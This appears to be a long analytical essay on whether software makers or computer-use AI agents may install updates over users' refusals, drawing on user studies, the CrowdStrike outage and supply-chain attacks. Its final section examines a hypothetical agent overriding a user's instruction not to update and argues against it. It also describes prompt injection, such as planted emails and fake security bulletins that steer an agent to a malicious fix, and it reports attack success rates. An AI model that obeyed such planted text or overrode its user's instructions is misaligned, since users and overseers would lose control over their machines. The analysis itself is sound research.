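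## Whether people who refuse updates know what they are refusing

A soft paternalist's case for overriding a refusal depends on how much the person refusing knows, as with the man at Mill's bridge. Researchers, mostly studying small groups, have found plenty of confusion about updates, but some people who had deliberately changed their settings understood them well.

### What Windows users believed and what their computers did

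In *Out of the Loop*, Wash, Rader and colleagues (2014) studied 37 graduate students with no training in managing computers. They interviewed and surveyed the students about updates, and copied the settings and update logs from each student's Windows 7 laptop. By default, Windows 7 downloaded updates and installed them at 3 a.m. if the user had not already done so.

Of the 37 students, 28 misunderstood something about how or when their computer updated. The most common mistake, which 14 made, was thinking that Windows only announced updates, when it also installed them. Four thought automatic updates were off when they were on, and two thought they were on when they were off.

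The researchers could also compare what 35 of the students wanted with what their computers did, and the two differed for 21 of them. Twelve computers were more secure than their owners intended and nine were less secure. Six of those nine belonged to people who meant to install updates at a convenient moment but rarely did so before Windows installed them automatically.

Six of the 37 laptops did not install updates automatically. Four owners had chosen a setting that notified them instead, and all four understood it. Three of them strongly objected to forced restarts and installed updates by hand later. The other two owners had automatic updates switched off but believed they were on. One of these two, whom the researchers call Nicole, thought it was important to install urgent updates, but Microsoft would have concluded from her settings that she had refused them.

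Wash and colleagues suspect that automation caused some of the confusion, because people who rarely decide about updates have little chance to learn how they work. Windows also made the settings hard to find. When a company makes settings hard to find, its users' confusion is a weak justification for overriding their choices.

### How one bad update leads to another refusal

*Betrayed by Updates* (Vaniea, Rader and Wash, 2014), by the same research group, examines why people avoid updates. It draws on interviews with what were evidently the same 37 students, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Some students feared unexpected changes. Others did not know what a program was for, or saw no reason to change one that worked.

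Apple's music program iTunes annoyed many of the students. Version 11 rearranged the screen, and a student called Lauren could no longer manage the songs on her old iPod. After that she refused every iTunes update. But the iTunes store displayed web pages, and an earlier version had fixed 163 security flaws, most of them in the part of the program that handled those pages. None of the students mentioned security in connection with iTunes, and Lauren probably didn't know that refusing updates could also mean missing security fixes.

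Another student, Justin, never updated Adobe Reader because he could not see what an update would do for a program that only displayed documents. Document viewers were then the third most common way for attackers to get into Windows computers. Java, which other programs need in order to run, was the second most common. Its maker had just released four updates in six weeks to fix serious flaws, and students who did not know what Java did found the constant requests to update infuriating. Releasing urgent fixes so often probably made some people less willing to install them.

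### Whether careful users know more

For *Do or Do Not, There Is No Try* (2016), Forget, Pearman and colleagues analysed data collected over nine months by monitoring software on 73 home computers. They also interviewed 15 of the owners, mostly women, with a median age of 63. Eight wanted to manage their computer's security themselves, but their computers were not reliably more secure than those of the other seven, who ignored security or left it to someone else.

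Carl and John, both in the first group, were the only two who had set Windows to ask before installing updates. Both had had bad experiences with updates. Carl installed them regularly, while John read the descriptions, picked the ones that seemed useful and missed several important ones. Only their update histories show this difference. Even after interviewing John, the researchers could not tell whether he knew that Windows updates might contain security fixes.

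Hailey, who left security to her daughter, sometimes refused Java updates because "I'm always afraid I'm gonna do something wrong". She was trying to keep her computer safe but made it less safe by refusing. This is about the clearest case for soft paternalism in these studies, although a phone call from her daughter would probably have been enough.

Mathur and Chetty (2017), in *Impact of User Characteristics on Attitudes Towards Automatic Mobile Application Updates*, surveyed Android users and found that those who avoided automatic app updates tended to take fewer risks and pay more attention to security. They were also more likely to have had a bad experience with an update. Of the 477 people included in the analysis, 39% had regretted an update, and their odds of updating by hand were nearly three times as high as those of the rest.

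But people who update by hand may still install every update, and checking links carefully doesn't require knowing what a particular update fixes. The respondents were also paid online workers describing their own habits, so they may differ from phone owners in general.

### Reasons a maker cannot see

Some recent work describes people who refuse or delay updates for reasons that have little to do with ignorance. *Bless his heart... he thought all we did was push a button* (2026), an interview study of American election workers, describes the choice officials face when someone finds a flaw in voting equipment shortly before polling day. They can keep the flawed version, which everyone has trained on, or rely on every local official to install a complicated update quickly. The equipment's maker may know about the flaw, but it does not know how well each county's staff would cope with a new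 screen.

Technicians who recover files from old devices often need old computers to do it. *Data Repair* (2026) quotes one who blocks updates on Windows 7 machines because newer drivers and browsers often do not work on them. He usually keeps the machines offline, partly to avoid viruses, and this removes much of the danger the updates would address. Some of the technicians also blocked updates because updates cause trouble with pirated software.

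Waiting can also be a security measure. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) summarises a meeting of software security practitioners at which one participant described holding back new releases for between a day and several weeks, to give the vendor time to find and fix any flaws. One package installation tool has a setting for this. Someone who uses it is weighing the danger of leaving an old flaw unfixed against the danger of installing a new one.

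These people are professionals, so we can infer little from them about how many home users have equally good reasons to refuse. But their example shows that a refusal can be sensible even when it looks reckless to the software's maker.

### Herley's argument

Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security advice are often making a rational choice. In his view, advice is worth following only if it takes less effort than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. A precaution that takes longer than that each day uses more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

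Herley, who worked at Microsoft, applied this to passwords, fake websites and browser warnings. It can also apply to updates, as in this example with invented numbers. If installing every update cuts the yearly chance of an infection from 4% to 1%, and each infection takes up ten hours of the user's time, updating saves an average of 18 minutes a year, or 90 seconds for each of twelve monthly updates.

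- **A restart that takes five minutes of the owner's time** costs an hour a year to save 18 minutes, so the owner does better to refuse.
- **An overnight update that takes 30 seconds of attention** costs six minutes a year, so it is worth installing.
- **A 1-in-200 chance that an update takes five hours to put right** costs 90 seconds on average, which cancels the whole benefit.

For an owner who would lose 40 hours to an infection, each update is worth up to six minutes of their time. Two owners who would lose different amounts of time can therefore make opposite choices and both be right. This calculation leaves out harm to other people, and owners may leave it out too. Fagan and Khan (2016), in *Why Do They Do What They Do?*, found that individual reasons outweighed social ones when people decided whether to follow security advice.

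Herley also treated what users do as evidence of what they have decided, but the studies of Windows users are evidence against this. When 21 of 35 people have a computer that does not do what they want, their behaviour is a poor guide to their decisions. Justin may have been right to skip the updates, but only by luck, because he does not seem to have weighed the risk of an old Adobe Reader at all.

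Still, Herley's argument is a problem for anyone who wants to override uninformed refusals. A user's ignorance removes one objection to an override, but it doesn't show that the override would help. If the update causes Justin more trouble than it prevents, installing it over his refusal leaves him worse off, however little he knows. Herley accepted that much security advice is beneficial, but complained that nobody had good figures on how often users come to harm. Without those figures, a maker can't properly weigh an update's benefit against the trouble it causes either.

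### Three kinds of refuser

The people in these studies refuse for three main reasons, and each leaves different traces on a computer.

| Refuser | Examples | What a system could observe | What might change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the risk | Hailey, Justin | Closes the message without opening the details; accepts after an explanation | A plain account of the flaw |
| Knows the risk and has a reason the system cannot see | Election officials, file-recovery technicians | Refuses for a set period and then installs; keeps the machine offline | A later date, or nothing |
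| Distrusts the maker | Lauren | Refuses one maker's updates but accepts others; began refusing after a particular update | Security fixes without other changes; a way to undo the update |

One person can belong in two rows. Lauren distrusted Apple and probably also didn't know about the security fixes. She might still have refused the update if someone had told her about them.

The traces are also easy to misread. A person who closes a message at once may never have understood it, or may have decided months ago. Some practical obstacles are easier to detect. A phone can measure its free storage, for example, and six of 13 Android users interviewed had little or none left for updates. The system would have to ask about most other reasons. Guessing them from people's behavior would require much of the data that Forget and colleagues collected, including browsing records, and their participants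 had agreed to this and were paid.

The remedy depends on why someone refuses updates. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a review of why organisations leave flaws unpatched, lists measures that range from installing updates over lunch to cutting off staff who refuse. A lunchtime update suits someone who hates interruptions, but it would not help win Lauren back.

None of these studies sorts refusals into the three groups, so only rough estimates are possible. Of the six Windows laptops that did not update automatically, two belonged to people who had not meant to refuse. Three of the other owners objected to restarts and seemed to know that updates mattered, which puts them in the second group. Six laptops are far too few to estimate how common each group is among the public.

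The Android survey better shows how much of the opposition is to security fixes themselves. Of 460 people who rated how comfortable they were with automatic updates, 37 disliked them for any purpose. Another 34 disliked automatic feature updates but were mostly comfortable with automatic security updates. So nearly half of the 71 people most opposed to automatic feature updates would probably accept security fixes that came separately. The ratings do not show whether the other 37 objected out of ignorance, distrust or lack of time.

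Larger surveys also leave unclear whether people who refuse updates know the risk. *The Hidden Dangers of Outdated Software* (2025) cites a security company's finding that 35% of individuals do not apply updates, some because of interruptions or compatibility problems. People could give either of those reasons whether or not they knew the risk.

### An experiment that would settle it

A software maker could measure how many refusals come from missing information. It could randomly divide 2,000 owners who have just declined a security update into two equal groups. One group would see the same request again. The other would first read two plain sentences explaining what the flaw lets an attacker do and what the update changes. The software maker would also ask everyone why they had refused.

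Suppose 150 of the 1,000 owners in the first group now accept, compared with 650 in the second. The explanation then changed about 500 people's answers, so about 500 of the 850 refusals in the first group came from missing information. The 350 who read the explanation and still refuse have made an informed choice.

Even this result would give little support to forced updates. The 500 people who changed their minds would accept the update, so nobody would need to override them. Soft paternalism could justify an override mainly when the owner cannot get an explanation in time or cannot understand it. If the explanation changed hardly anyone's mind, most refusals would be informed, and the case for overriding them for the owner's own good would be even weaker.

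*Am I Infected?* (2025) describes a survey that could help in writing questions for people who refuse updates. A service that checks home devices for security problems emailed 367 users whose devices were at risk. It asked those who had given up on a repair whether they had failed to understand why it was needed, find the device, start the repair or finish it. Only 90 people answered, and all of them had asked for the check. A question on the update screen would reach people with less interest in security. Some would close it unread, though, and an experiment that used it could not show what those people knew.

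The maker should also follow both groups for a year and count infections and failed updates. Those counts would supply the figures missing from Herley's calculation and show whether the people who kept refusing were right.

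## How forced updates go wrong and who bears the loss

An owner who refuses a good update usually suffers for their own mistake, but when a maker installs a bad update over a refusal, the owner's computer stops working because of the maker's mistake. The case for overriding refusals therefore depends on how often makers are wrong and whether they pay for the damage.

### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

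CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that organisations install on their computers to catch attackers. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, and loads early to detect malware that starts before other programs. Windows can close an ordinary program that makes a serious error and keep running, but a serious error in the kernel stops the whole machine.

CrowdStrike releases new versions of the Falcon program and, between versions, sends small content files that describe suspicious behaviour, so that Falcon can recognise new attacks without a change to its code. The file that failed, Channel File 291, described ways attackers misuse a mechanism that Windows programs use to exchange messages.

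CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a Falcon version released that February. The specification for these content files listed 21 pieces of information for Falcon to check, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. At first this did no harm, because every description had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never needed to check that item. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new descriptions, one of which required a particular value in the 21st place. When Falcon tried to read the missing item, it read past the end of the list into other memory and crashed Windows.

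CrowdStrike had tested the feature, but all 12 of its automated test cases also had a wildcard in the 21st place. A separate program checked each new content file before release, but it checked this one as if Falcon would supply all 21 pieces, so it approved the file. CrowdStrike did not run the new descriptions in Falcon itself or try them on a small group of customers before sending them out.

*The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers that airlines, banks, hospitals and broadcasters depended on. CrowdStrike sent out a corrected file 78 minutes after the crashes began, according to the timeline in *Post-mortem · Deploy / operator error*, but computers that could not start were unable to receive it. Someone had to start each one in a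 repair mode and delete the bad file, often after typing a recovery key because the disk was encrypted. By 29 July, about 99% of the machines running Falcon were back online.

### Why customers' settings did not stop it

CrowdStrike let customers stay one or two versions behind the latest release of Falcon, so that others would encounter any faults first. That setting covered the program but not the content files, so a customer running an older version could receive the faulty file at the same time as everyone else.

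CrowdStrike made the exception because a description of a new attack is of little use if it arrives weeks late. It also points out that the files contain configuration data and no code, but customers who delay new versions are presumably trying to avoid crashes, which data can also cause. Microsoft makes a similar exception for Windows' antivirus data.

Fortune (2024) reported that within days CrowdStrike promised to release content files gradually and give customers more control over them. By early August it had added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. That check alone would have prevented the crash. CrowdStrike also began testing every new description, releasing each one in stages, and letting customers choose where and when to install them. If CrowdStrike can offer that choice now, urgency was a weak reason not to offer it before.

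### Delta's claim that it had declined updates

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, more than any other American airline. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court in October 2024. Delta says in its complaint that it had not enabled automatic updates because it wanted to control what changed on its computers, and that CrowdStrike committed trespass by installing the file anyway. Their contract also barred CrowdStrike from adding any unauthorised "back door".

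The complaint doesn't make clear whether Delta switched automatic updates off or never switched them on. Leaving a setting alone is closer to silence than to an explicit refusal. Delta's stated reason for the setting suggests a deliberate decision, but the court will need evidence of what Delta chose and what the setting was supposed to cover. If it covered only new versions of Falcon, CrowdStrike can argue that Delta never declined content files.

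On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta's main claims against CrowdStrike continue. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes her as writing that Delta had sufficiently alleged that CrowdStrike "knowingly" gained unauthorised access. She also allowed the gross negligence claim, partly because Delta alleged that a test on a single computer would have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike's own account makes that allegation plausible. She has not found that CrowdStrike trespassed, because at this stage a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations are true. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes her reference to the "indulgent standards" that apply.

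CrowdStrike's main defence is the contract, which limits what either company can recover from the other. Its motion to dismiss, reported by NBC Philadelphia, argued that Delta was trying to get round the limit by presenting a contract dispute as a wrongful injury. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages to be in the "single-digit millions". Stempel's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reports that Delta puts its losses at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel.

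CrowdStrike and Microsoft also blame Delta's slow recovery on its old computer systems and its refusal of help. Other airlines recovered faster, so Delta may be responsible for some of its losses. That could reduce the damages, but it doesn't affect whether CrowdStrike had permission to install the file.

The judge was less sympathetic to Delta on money. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* quotes her view that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have written a different contract. A home user can't negotiate the terms of a software contract. In mid-2026 the two companies were still gathering evidence, according to CrowdStrike's quarterly report.

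### Who has paid so far

| Who lost money | Whom they turned to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | CrowdStrike | Trespass and gross negligence claims still open in mid-2026 |
| Airline passengers | CrowdStrike | Dismissed in June 2025; appeal failed in May 2026 |
| Delta's passengers | Delta | A judge let a proposed class action over refunds proceed in May 2025 |
| CrowdStrike's shareholders | CrowdStrike | Dismissed in January 2026, with no appeal |
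| United Airlines | Its insurer | The insurer denies owing anything |

The passengers who sued CrowdStrike had paid for hotels, new flights and replacement medication. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025) reports that they lost because a federal law deregulating airlines blocked their claims, as it would have blocked the same claims against the airlines. United's insurer says third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

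CrowdStrike's costs were far smaller than its customers' losses. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* records expenses from the incident of $60.1 million in one financial year and $117.7 million in the next, after subtracting expected insurance payments. Expenses in the following quarter were $18.1 million. The total is about $196 million, or $23 for each crashed computer, and much of it was presumably for lawyers and other advisers. CrowdStrike describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and says insurance will cover them.

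Passengers had no say in whether an airline installed Falcon or accepted its updates, so their losses were an externality of the update. Anyone who defends forced updates by citing harm to others also has to count the harm that bad updates cause to others. Goldstein's award from Microsoft is a rare case of an individual recovering losses caused by an update.

### Lost files, stalled cars and computers that would not start

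Microsoft released its October 2018 update for Windows 10 on 2 October and withdrew it four days later because some people had lost files. The fault affected people who had moved a folder such as Documents elsewhere but left some files in the old location. The update treated the old folder as an unwanted duplicate and deleted it with everything inside. Microsoft said it had received reports of lost files for about one in 10,000 installations. Volunteer testers had reported the problem before the release, but Microsoft missed their reports among thousands of others.

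The update had reached only people who went looking for it, because Microsoft had not yet started installing it automatically. Those who waited kept their files, and because this was a feature update, most of them gave up little by waiting.

In October 2025, Stellantis, which makes Jeeps, sent out a faulty software update for its Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. Some of the cars lost drive power while moving, including on highways. Stellantis withdrew the update, sent a correction within about a day, and told owners who had not yet installed the first version to ignore the prompt. The narrowest case for overriding a user's choice is to prevent harm such as injury, and this update created a danger of injury. A test that only restarts a parked car would miss a fault like this, which appears while the car is moving.

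A Windows security update in January 2026 left some business computers stuck on a black screen and unable to start. Their owners had to repair them by hand from a recovery menu (Windows Latest, 2026). According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft Releases Fix for Windows 11 Black Screen and Boot Failure* (2026), a faulty installation in December had left the machines in an inconsistent state, and the next update then stopped them from starting. Neowin's *Microsoft confirms some PCs cannot boot after recent update, explains what happened* (2026) reported that there was still no easy way to repair them at the end of January. Microsoft fixed the problem in February.

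The January update also slowed games and caused visual glitches for some people with Nvidia graphics cards. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft issues emergency update for Windows 11* reports that Nvidia advised them to uninstall it temporarily. Because Microsoft combines Windows fixes in one package, people who followed that advice also lost the month's security fixes.

### How often updates do harm

Software makers rarely publish what share of their updates cause harm or what share of machines are affected. razomua.media's *Windows 11 pulled an update within an hour* (2026) cites a count of more than 20 major problems with Windows 11 updates in 2025, and says Microsoft never disclosed how many computers the January 2026 fault affected. The problems counted in 2025 could have broken a few thousand machines or many millions.

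*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin et al., 2011) examined fixes to four large operating systems and found that at least 15% to 24% of those sampled were incorrect. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) covered more than 4,000 fixes in open-source software and found that nearly 5% harmed the software in some way and 7% failed to close the flaw completely. These are rates per fix, and many bad fixes affect only a few machines or cause minor trouble, so an owner cannot use them to estimate how likely an update is to break a particular computer.

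Software makers are now releasing many more fixes. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). If 5% of those fixes had harmful side effects, Microsoft would have released about 60 harmful fixes that month. Microsoft's rate may be quite different from that of open-source projects, but any company would find it hard to test 20 times as many fixes to the same standard.

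That month a series of outages hit American banks, airlines and government systems. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that bank executives and National Security Agency sources told Congress that rushed updates were responsible. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning from former security officials about the pressure to fix flaws quickly. These organisations chose to install the updates, but a software maker that forces updates on home users faces the same pressure.

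A maker with a good overall record may still be wrong about many of the people who refuse an update. Suppose an update would benefit 970 of 1,000 owners and harm the other 30. Fifty owners refuse it, and because some of them know their own machines, the fifty include 20 of the 30 it would harm. The maker is right about 97% of all owners but only 60% of those who refused. Apple's figures for all Macs, for instance, would not have shown Oakley's reason for refusing.

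### One mistake on a million machines

Suppose a million owners each decide separately about an update, and 1% of them make a mistake that breaks their computer. About 10,000 computers fail. Now suppose the maker decides for everyone, and for one update in 100 it makes a mistake that breaks all million computers. The average is still 10,000 failures per update, but the failures now happen all at once.

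Failures do more damage when they happen at the same time, because there are too few technicians to repair everything and the spare machines may be broken too. Delta says the CrowdStrike file crashed its backup systems as well as its main ones. Leaving every decision to owners does not remove this danger, since many owners can make the same mistake. WannaCry spread through computers whose owners had not installed an available update.

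A staged rollout reduces the damage from a central mistake. The maker first sends the update to a small share of machines, then sends it to more only if those keep working. This table compares an update sent to a million machines at once with one the maker stops after the first 1%, or 10,000 machines.

| Share of machines the fault breaks | Broken if sent to all at once | Broken if stopped at 1% |
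|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 |

If CrowdStrike had first sent the update file to 1% of the machines that crashed, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The machines failed almost as soon as they received the file, so even a short wait before sending it to the rest would have been enough to spot the problem.

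Rare faults are harder to catch. Users of about one installation in 10,000 reported the Windows fault that deleted files. At that rate, a first stage of 10,000 machines has a 37% chance of producing no reports. If a report does come in, the maker still has to notice it and realise that the update caused the problem.

Staging also leaves most machines unprotected for longer. Suppose a million machines need a fix, 10,000 get it in a first stage that lasts a day, and attackers infect one in 1,000 unpatched machines a day. The 990,000 machines that wait will suffer 990 infections. If the update has a fault that breaks one machine in 100, staging keeps 9,900 machines from breaking. If an infection is about as bad as a broken computer, waiting a day is worthwhile when at least one update in ten has such a fault. Waiting an hour would allow only about 41 infections, so it would be worthwhile if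 at least one update in 240 had such a fault. A maker facing a fast attack should therefore shorten the first stage, but it will rarely have good reason to skip it.

Some owners add their own stage to a rollout by waiting while others try the update. Beattie and colleagues calculated in 2002 that administrators did best to install security fixes either 10 or 30 days after release, when faulty ones had usually been discovered. Attackers now move much faster, so the best delay is probably shorter, but the reasoning still holds. It also suggests that a maker who overrides owners' refusals could at least update those owners last, since they have not agreed to test the update for everyone else.

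Some faults stay hidden until conditions change. In November 2026 Microsoft's email and Teams services failed because of a change it had made to its own servers in July. According to BRF's *Versteckter Softwarefehler legte Microsoft lahm*, the fault had caused no trouble for three months. The Russian-language report *Microsoft назвала причину масштабного сбоя сервисов* explains that the change had passed its tests, but mostly on less powerful machines, where the fault was milder. The services failed when extra traffic reached the servers while about 14% of their capacity was out of service. A first rollout stage lasting a day or a week would not have revealed the fault.

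### What a rollback can undo

A computer can roll back a failed update by keeping a copy of the old software and switching to it. Many phones have two copies of the operating system. They install an update on the copy not in use, restart from it, and return to the other copy if the new one does not start.

Rollback works only if the part of the machine that performs it still runs. CrowdStrike withdrew its bad file quickly, but the computers crashed before they could connect and receive the correction. Delta complains that the file included no way to roll it back, so Delta's staff had to repair the machines one at a time. A safer design would have let CrowdStrike's Falcon software restore its previous content file automatically after a failed start.

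Restoring the old software also does not undo everything the update did. People who went back to the earlier version of Windows in 2018 did not recover their deleted files unless they had a separate backup. A rollback cannot reinstate a cancelled flight, and it comes too late for a driver whose car has just lost power in traffic.

Reinstalling an older version also reopens any flaw that the update had closed. Attackers can install an old version on a machine to exploit a known flaw, so makers often block such downgrades. The block protects owners but may also stop them from undoing a bad update. Makers can reduce this conflict by allowing a return to the last working version for a limited time and quickly releasing a corrected update.

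Separating security fixes from other changes makes it easier to undo one without the other, but a fix can fail if it's installed without a change it depends on. Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator of kernel.org, the site that distributes the Linux kernel, recalls that an automatic security update once took all of the site's systems offline. The update depended on a change to another program that nobody had labelled as a security fix, so the systems didn't install that change. The administrators then stopped automatic updates on all their critical machines. Makers that offer security fixes separately have to test them on machines that lack the other updates.

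### When attackers control the updates

A maker's power to change software on many machines is also valuable to anyone who can take it over. In 2017 hackers from Russian military intelligence broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, a tax program that many Ukrainian businesses used. They hid a back door in the program's updates and used it to release NotPetya, malware that scrambled computers' data beyond recovery. NotPetya spread through company networks around the world, and the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk alone had to reinstall the software on 45,000 computers.

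NotPetya entered businesses through an update to M.E.Doc, then spread partly through a flaw that WannaCry had used a month earlier. Microsoft had already released an update that fixed the flaw, and installing it gave some protection. To the businesses that received them, both updates seemed routine and came from companies they trusted.

Russian foreign intelligence hacked SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. The hackers altered Orion while SolarWinds was building it, so SolarWinds signed the infected updates and customers' computers accepted them as genuine. Up to 18,000 organisations installed the updates between March and June 2020. The hackers then broke further into about 100 companies and nine US government agencies. Their code stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, long enough to outlast a short first stage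 of a staged rollout.

The attack on Notepad++, a free text editor, was much narrower. Starting in June 2025, hackers who were probably working for the Chinese government used a break-in at its hosting company to redirect selected users' update requests to servers the hackers controlled. Older versions of the updater did not properly check the signatures on downloads. The developer tightened those checks in December and gave a full account of the attack in February 2026. Public complaints were unlikely to reveal the attack because most users still received the genuine update.

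These attacks did not depend on overriding anyone's choice. SolarWinds' customers generally installed the updates themselves, and Notepad++ prompts its users before updating. Having a choice gave these users little protection, because they had no way to tell that the update was malicious. The people who escaped by not updating were mostly lucky, and skipping the next genuine fix might have left them open to a different attack.

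If nobody can refuse updates, whoever takes control of the update system can reach every machine it serves. AI agents face a corresponding danger from prompt injection, in which text planted by an outsider redirects a system the user trusts. Software makers can reduce the risk to updates by guarding their signing keys and having several people approve each release. Owners also need a way to stop updates once they learn of a break-in. When the SolarWinds attack came to light in December 2020, the US government's cybersecurity agency ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected Orion systems immediately. An owner who cannot switch updates off would have to take the whole computer off the network to get the same protection.

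## Whether the precedent carries over to a computer-use agent

An agent can already change a machine much as an updater does. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can install and test software by itself while operating a computer. But an updater follows rules that engineers wrote in advance for millions of machines, while an agent decides what to do as it works, for one user it can talk to.

### An updater and an agent compared

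| | Updater | Agent | Case for overriding a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts for | The software's maker | The user who set the task | Weaker |
| Who decides to install | Engineers, for every machine | A model, for this machine | Stronger if it knows the machine well |
| What someone has tested | The update, on many machines | The update, but not the decision to install it here and now | Weaker |
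| Can it ask? | Only fixed questions, such as "now or tonight?" | Anything, in ordinary words | Weaker while the user can reply |
| Can it take in a reason? | No | Yes | Weaker |
| Can outsiders deceive it? | Usually only by breaking into the maker or its suppliers | Planted text may be enough | Weaker |

The best argument for giving an agent more freedom than an updater is that the agent knows more about the machine. It can see that a simulation is running, look up whether the update conflicts with the user's other software, and copy important files before installing it. A careful agent might therefore install fewer harmful updates than Microsoft or Apple does.

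A computer-use agent has less need to override its user than a software maker does. Makers can argue that they have no practical way to discuss each update with millions of owners, but an agent can explain a flaw in the software to its user, learn that a simulation has to finish by Friday, and change its plan.

An agent's decision to override a user is harder to test than a software update. A software maker can release an update to a small group of machines first and check for problems, but nobody can do that for a decision a model makes once, on one computer. Developers test their models on thousands of sample tasks, which gives some evidence that a model's judgement is good in general, but not that it is right in a particular case. Because many people use the same model, a flaw in its judgement could still affect many machines at once.

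### What the user has delegated

The law of agency covers people who act on someone else's behalf, such as brokers. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard American summary of that law, they may do only what the principal (the person they act for) has asked of them and acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) applies this rule to AI agents.

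If a user asks an agent to get a program running and the program needs a newer version of Windows, installing that version may be incidental to the task. In the earlier example, the update can't be incidental, because the user told the agent on Tuesday not to update or restart until Friday. The agent has no authority to install the update before then, even if it would benefit the user.

Older American agency law let an agent exceed its usual authority in an emergency to prevent a serious loss, if it could not reach the principal and its instructions did not cover the situation. The user's instruction does cover updates, although the user gave it before anyone announced the flaw. So the emergency exception might help an agent whose user is out of contact, but not one whose user would see a message within minutes.

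Agency law does not fit software exactly. The Restatement treats programs as tools of the people who use them, since a program cannot hold rights or owe duties, and Wu concludes that the limits on authority apply to the company that provides the agent. American courts are still working out the consequences. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop its shopping agent from using Amazon's site for customers, because Amazon had withdrawn permission. In August an appeals court lifted the order. It found that the user was the one accessing Amazon, "with the help of the Assistant", partly because the agent ran on the user's own computer.

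Wu thinks a provider should share its user's permission while the agent is doing a task for the user, and lose it when the provider uses the access for its own ends. Installing a security fix the user doesn't want fits neither case. But the agent has access to the machine only because the user gave it, so it is hard to see what would entitle the agent to do something the user has forbidden. A software maker can at least point to a licence that makes updates mandatory.

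### Security warnings written by attackers

An agent learns about a flaw by reading about it, which leaves it open to prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. An agent told to summarise the inbox may follow them. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people.

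If agents were known to override a user's refusal in an emergency, attackers would fake emergencies, for example with a bulletin that describes a flaw being exploited and links to a "fix". An agent that followed the link could give the attacker full control of the machine. If the agent installed updates only through the operating system's own update program, the program's signature check would still protect it, so the fake bulletin might cause a needless restart but would not get malware installed.

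Developers have made these attacks much harder. According to figures Anthropic released in February 2026, as reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt against an agent operating a screen without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. In September, Anthropic reported that an attacker program that improves with practice succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) against Fable 5.1. The test scenarios may have changed between the two reports, so the rates are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor but gives no rate.

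Other results are less reassuring. When Fable 5.1 was operating a screen, an attacker with 15 tries had a 4.1% chance of succeeding with attacks collected from public competitions. In coding tasks, a stronger attacker program succeeded in 57% of attempts without extra safeguards and 13% with them. All the successes without safeguards came through an older model that takes over some of Fable's requests. Anthropic points out that this attacker had practised on the test scenarios and had 200 tries at each, which few real attackers could manage. Even a low success rate matters, though, because installing software against a user's wishes is the kind of action an attacker would most like to trigger.

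### The Friday update in numbers

In the Friday example, the agent found a bulletin on Wednesday about a flaw that attackers were already using. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an attack before Friday, which would cost the user $20,000, and a 5% chance that the update breaks software the user needs, which would cost $3,000. Leaving out the simulation for now, the expected loss is $400 without the update and $150 with it, so installing looks better by $250.

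However, the 5% is an average across all users, and people who refuse an update are more likely to be among those it would harm. Suppose the update would break software for 50 of 1,000 users, and 100 users refuse it, including 30 of those 50. Someone who refuses then has a 30% chance of trouble from the update. The expected loss from installing it rises to $900, which makes leaving the machine alone better by $500.

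The refusal could be weaker evidence and still change the answer. Installing becomes the worse choice once the chance of trouble passes 13.3%. Even if only 11 of the 50 had refused, along with the same 70 others, the chance would be almost 14%.

The agent can also see that a restart would end the simulation. Even at the original 5%, installing the update is worse if the lost run is worth more than $250 to the user. The agent may not know what the run is worth, but the user probably does.

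Asking first lets the agent use what the user knows. Suppose the user knows whether the update would break anything. If it would break something, the user says no and accepts the $400 risk of an attack. Otherwise, the user agrees and the agent installs the update safely.

| | 5% chance of broken software | 30% chance of broken software |
|---|---|---|
| Install without asking | $150 | $900 |
| Leave the machine alone | $400 | $400 |
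| Ask and follow the answer | $20 | $120 |

Waiting for a reply adds about $8 an hour in risk, since the $400 is spread over roughly two days, and the message takes a little of the user's time. Asking still costs the least in both columns, unless the reply takes most of a day and the agent's 5% figure was right.

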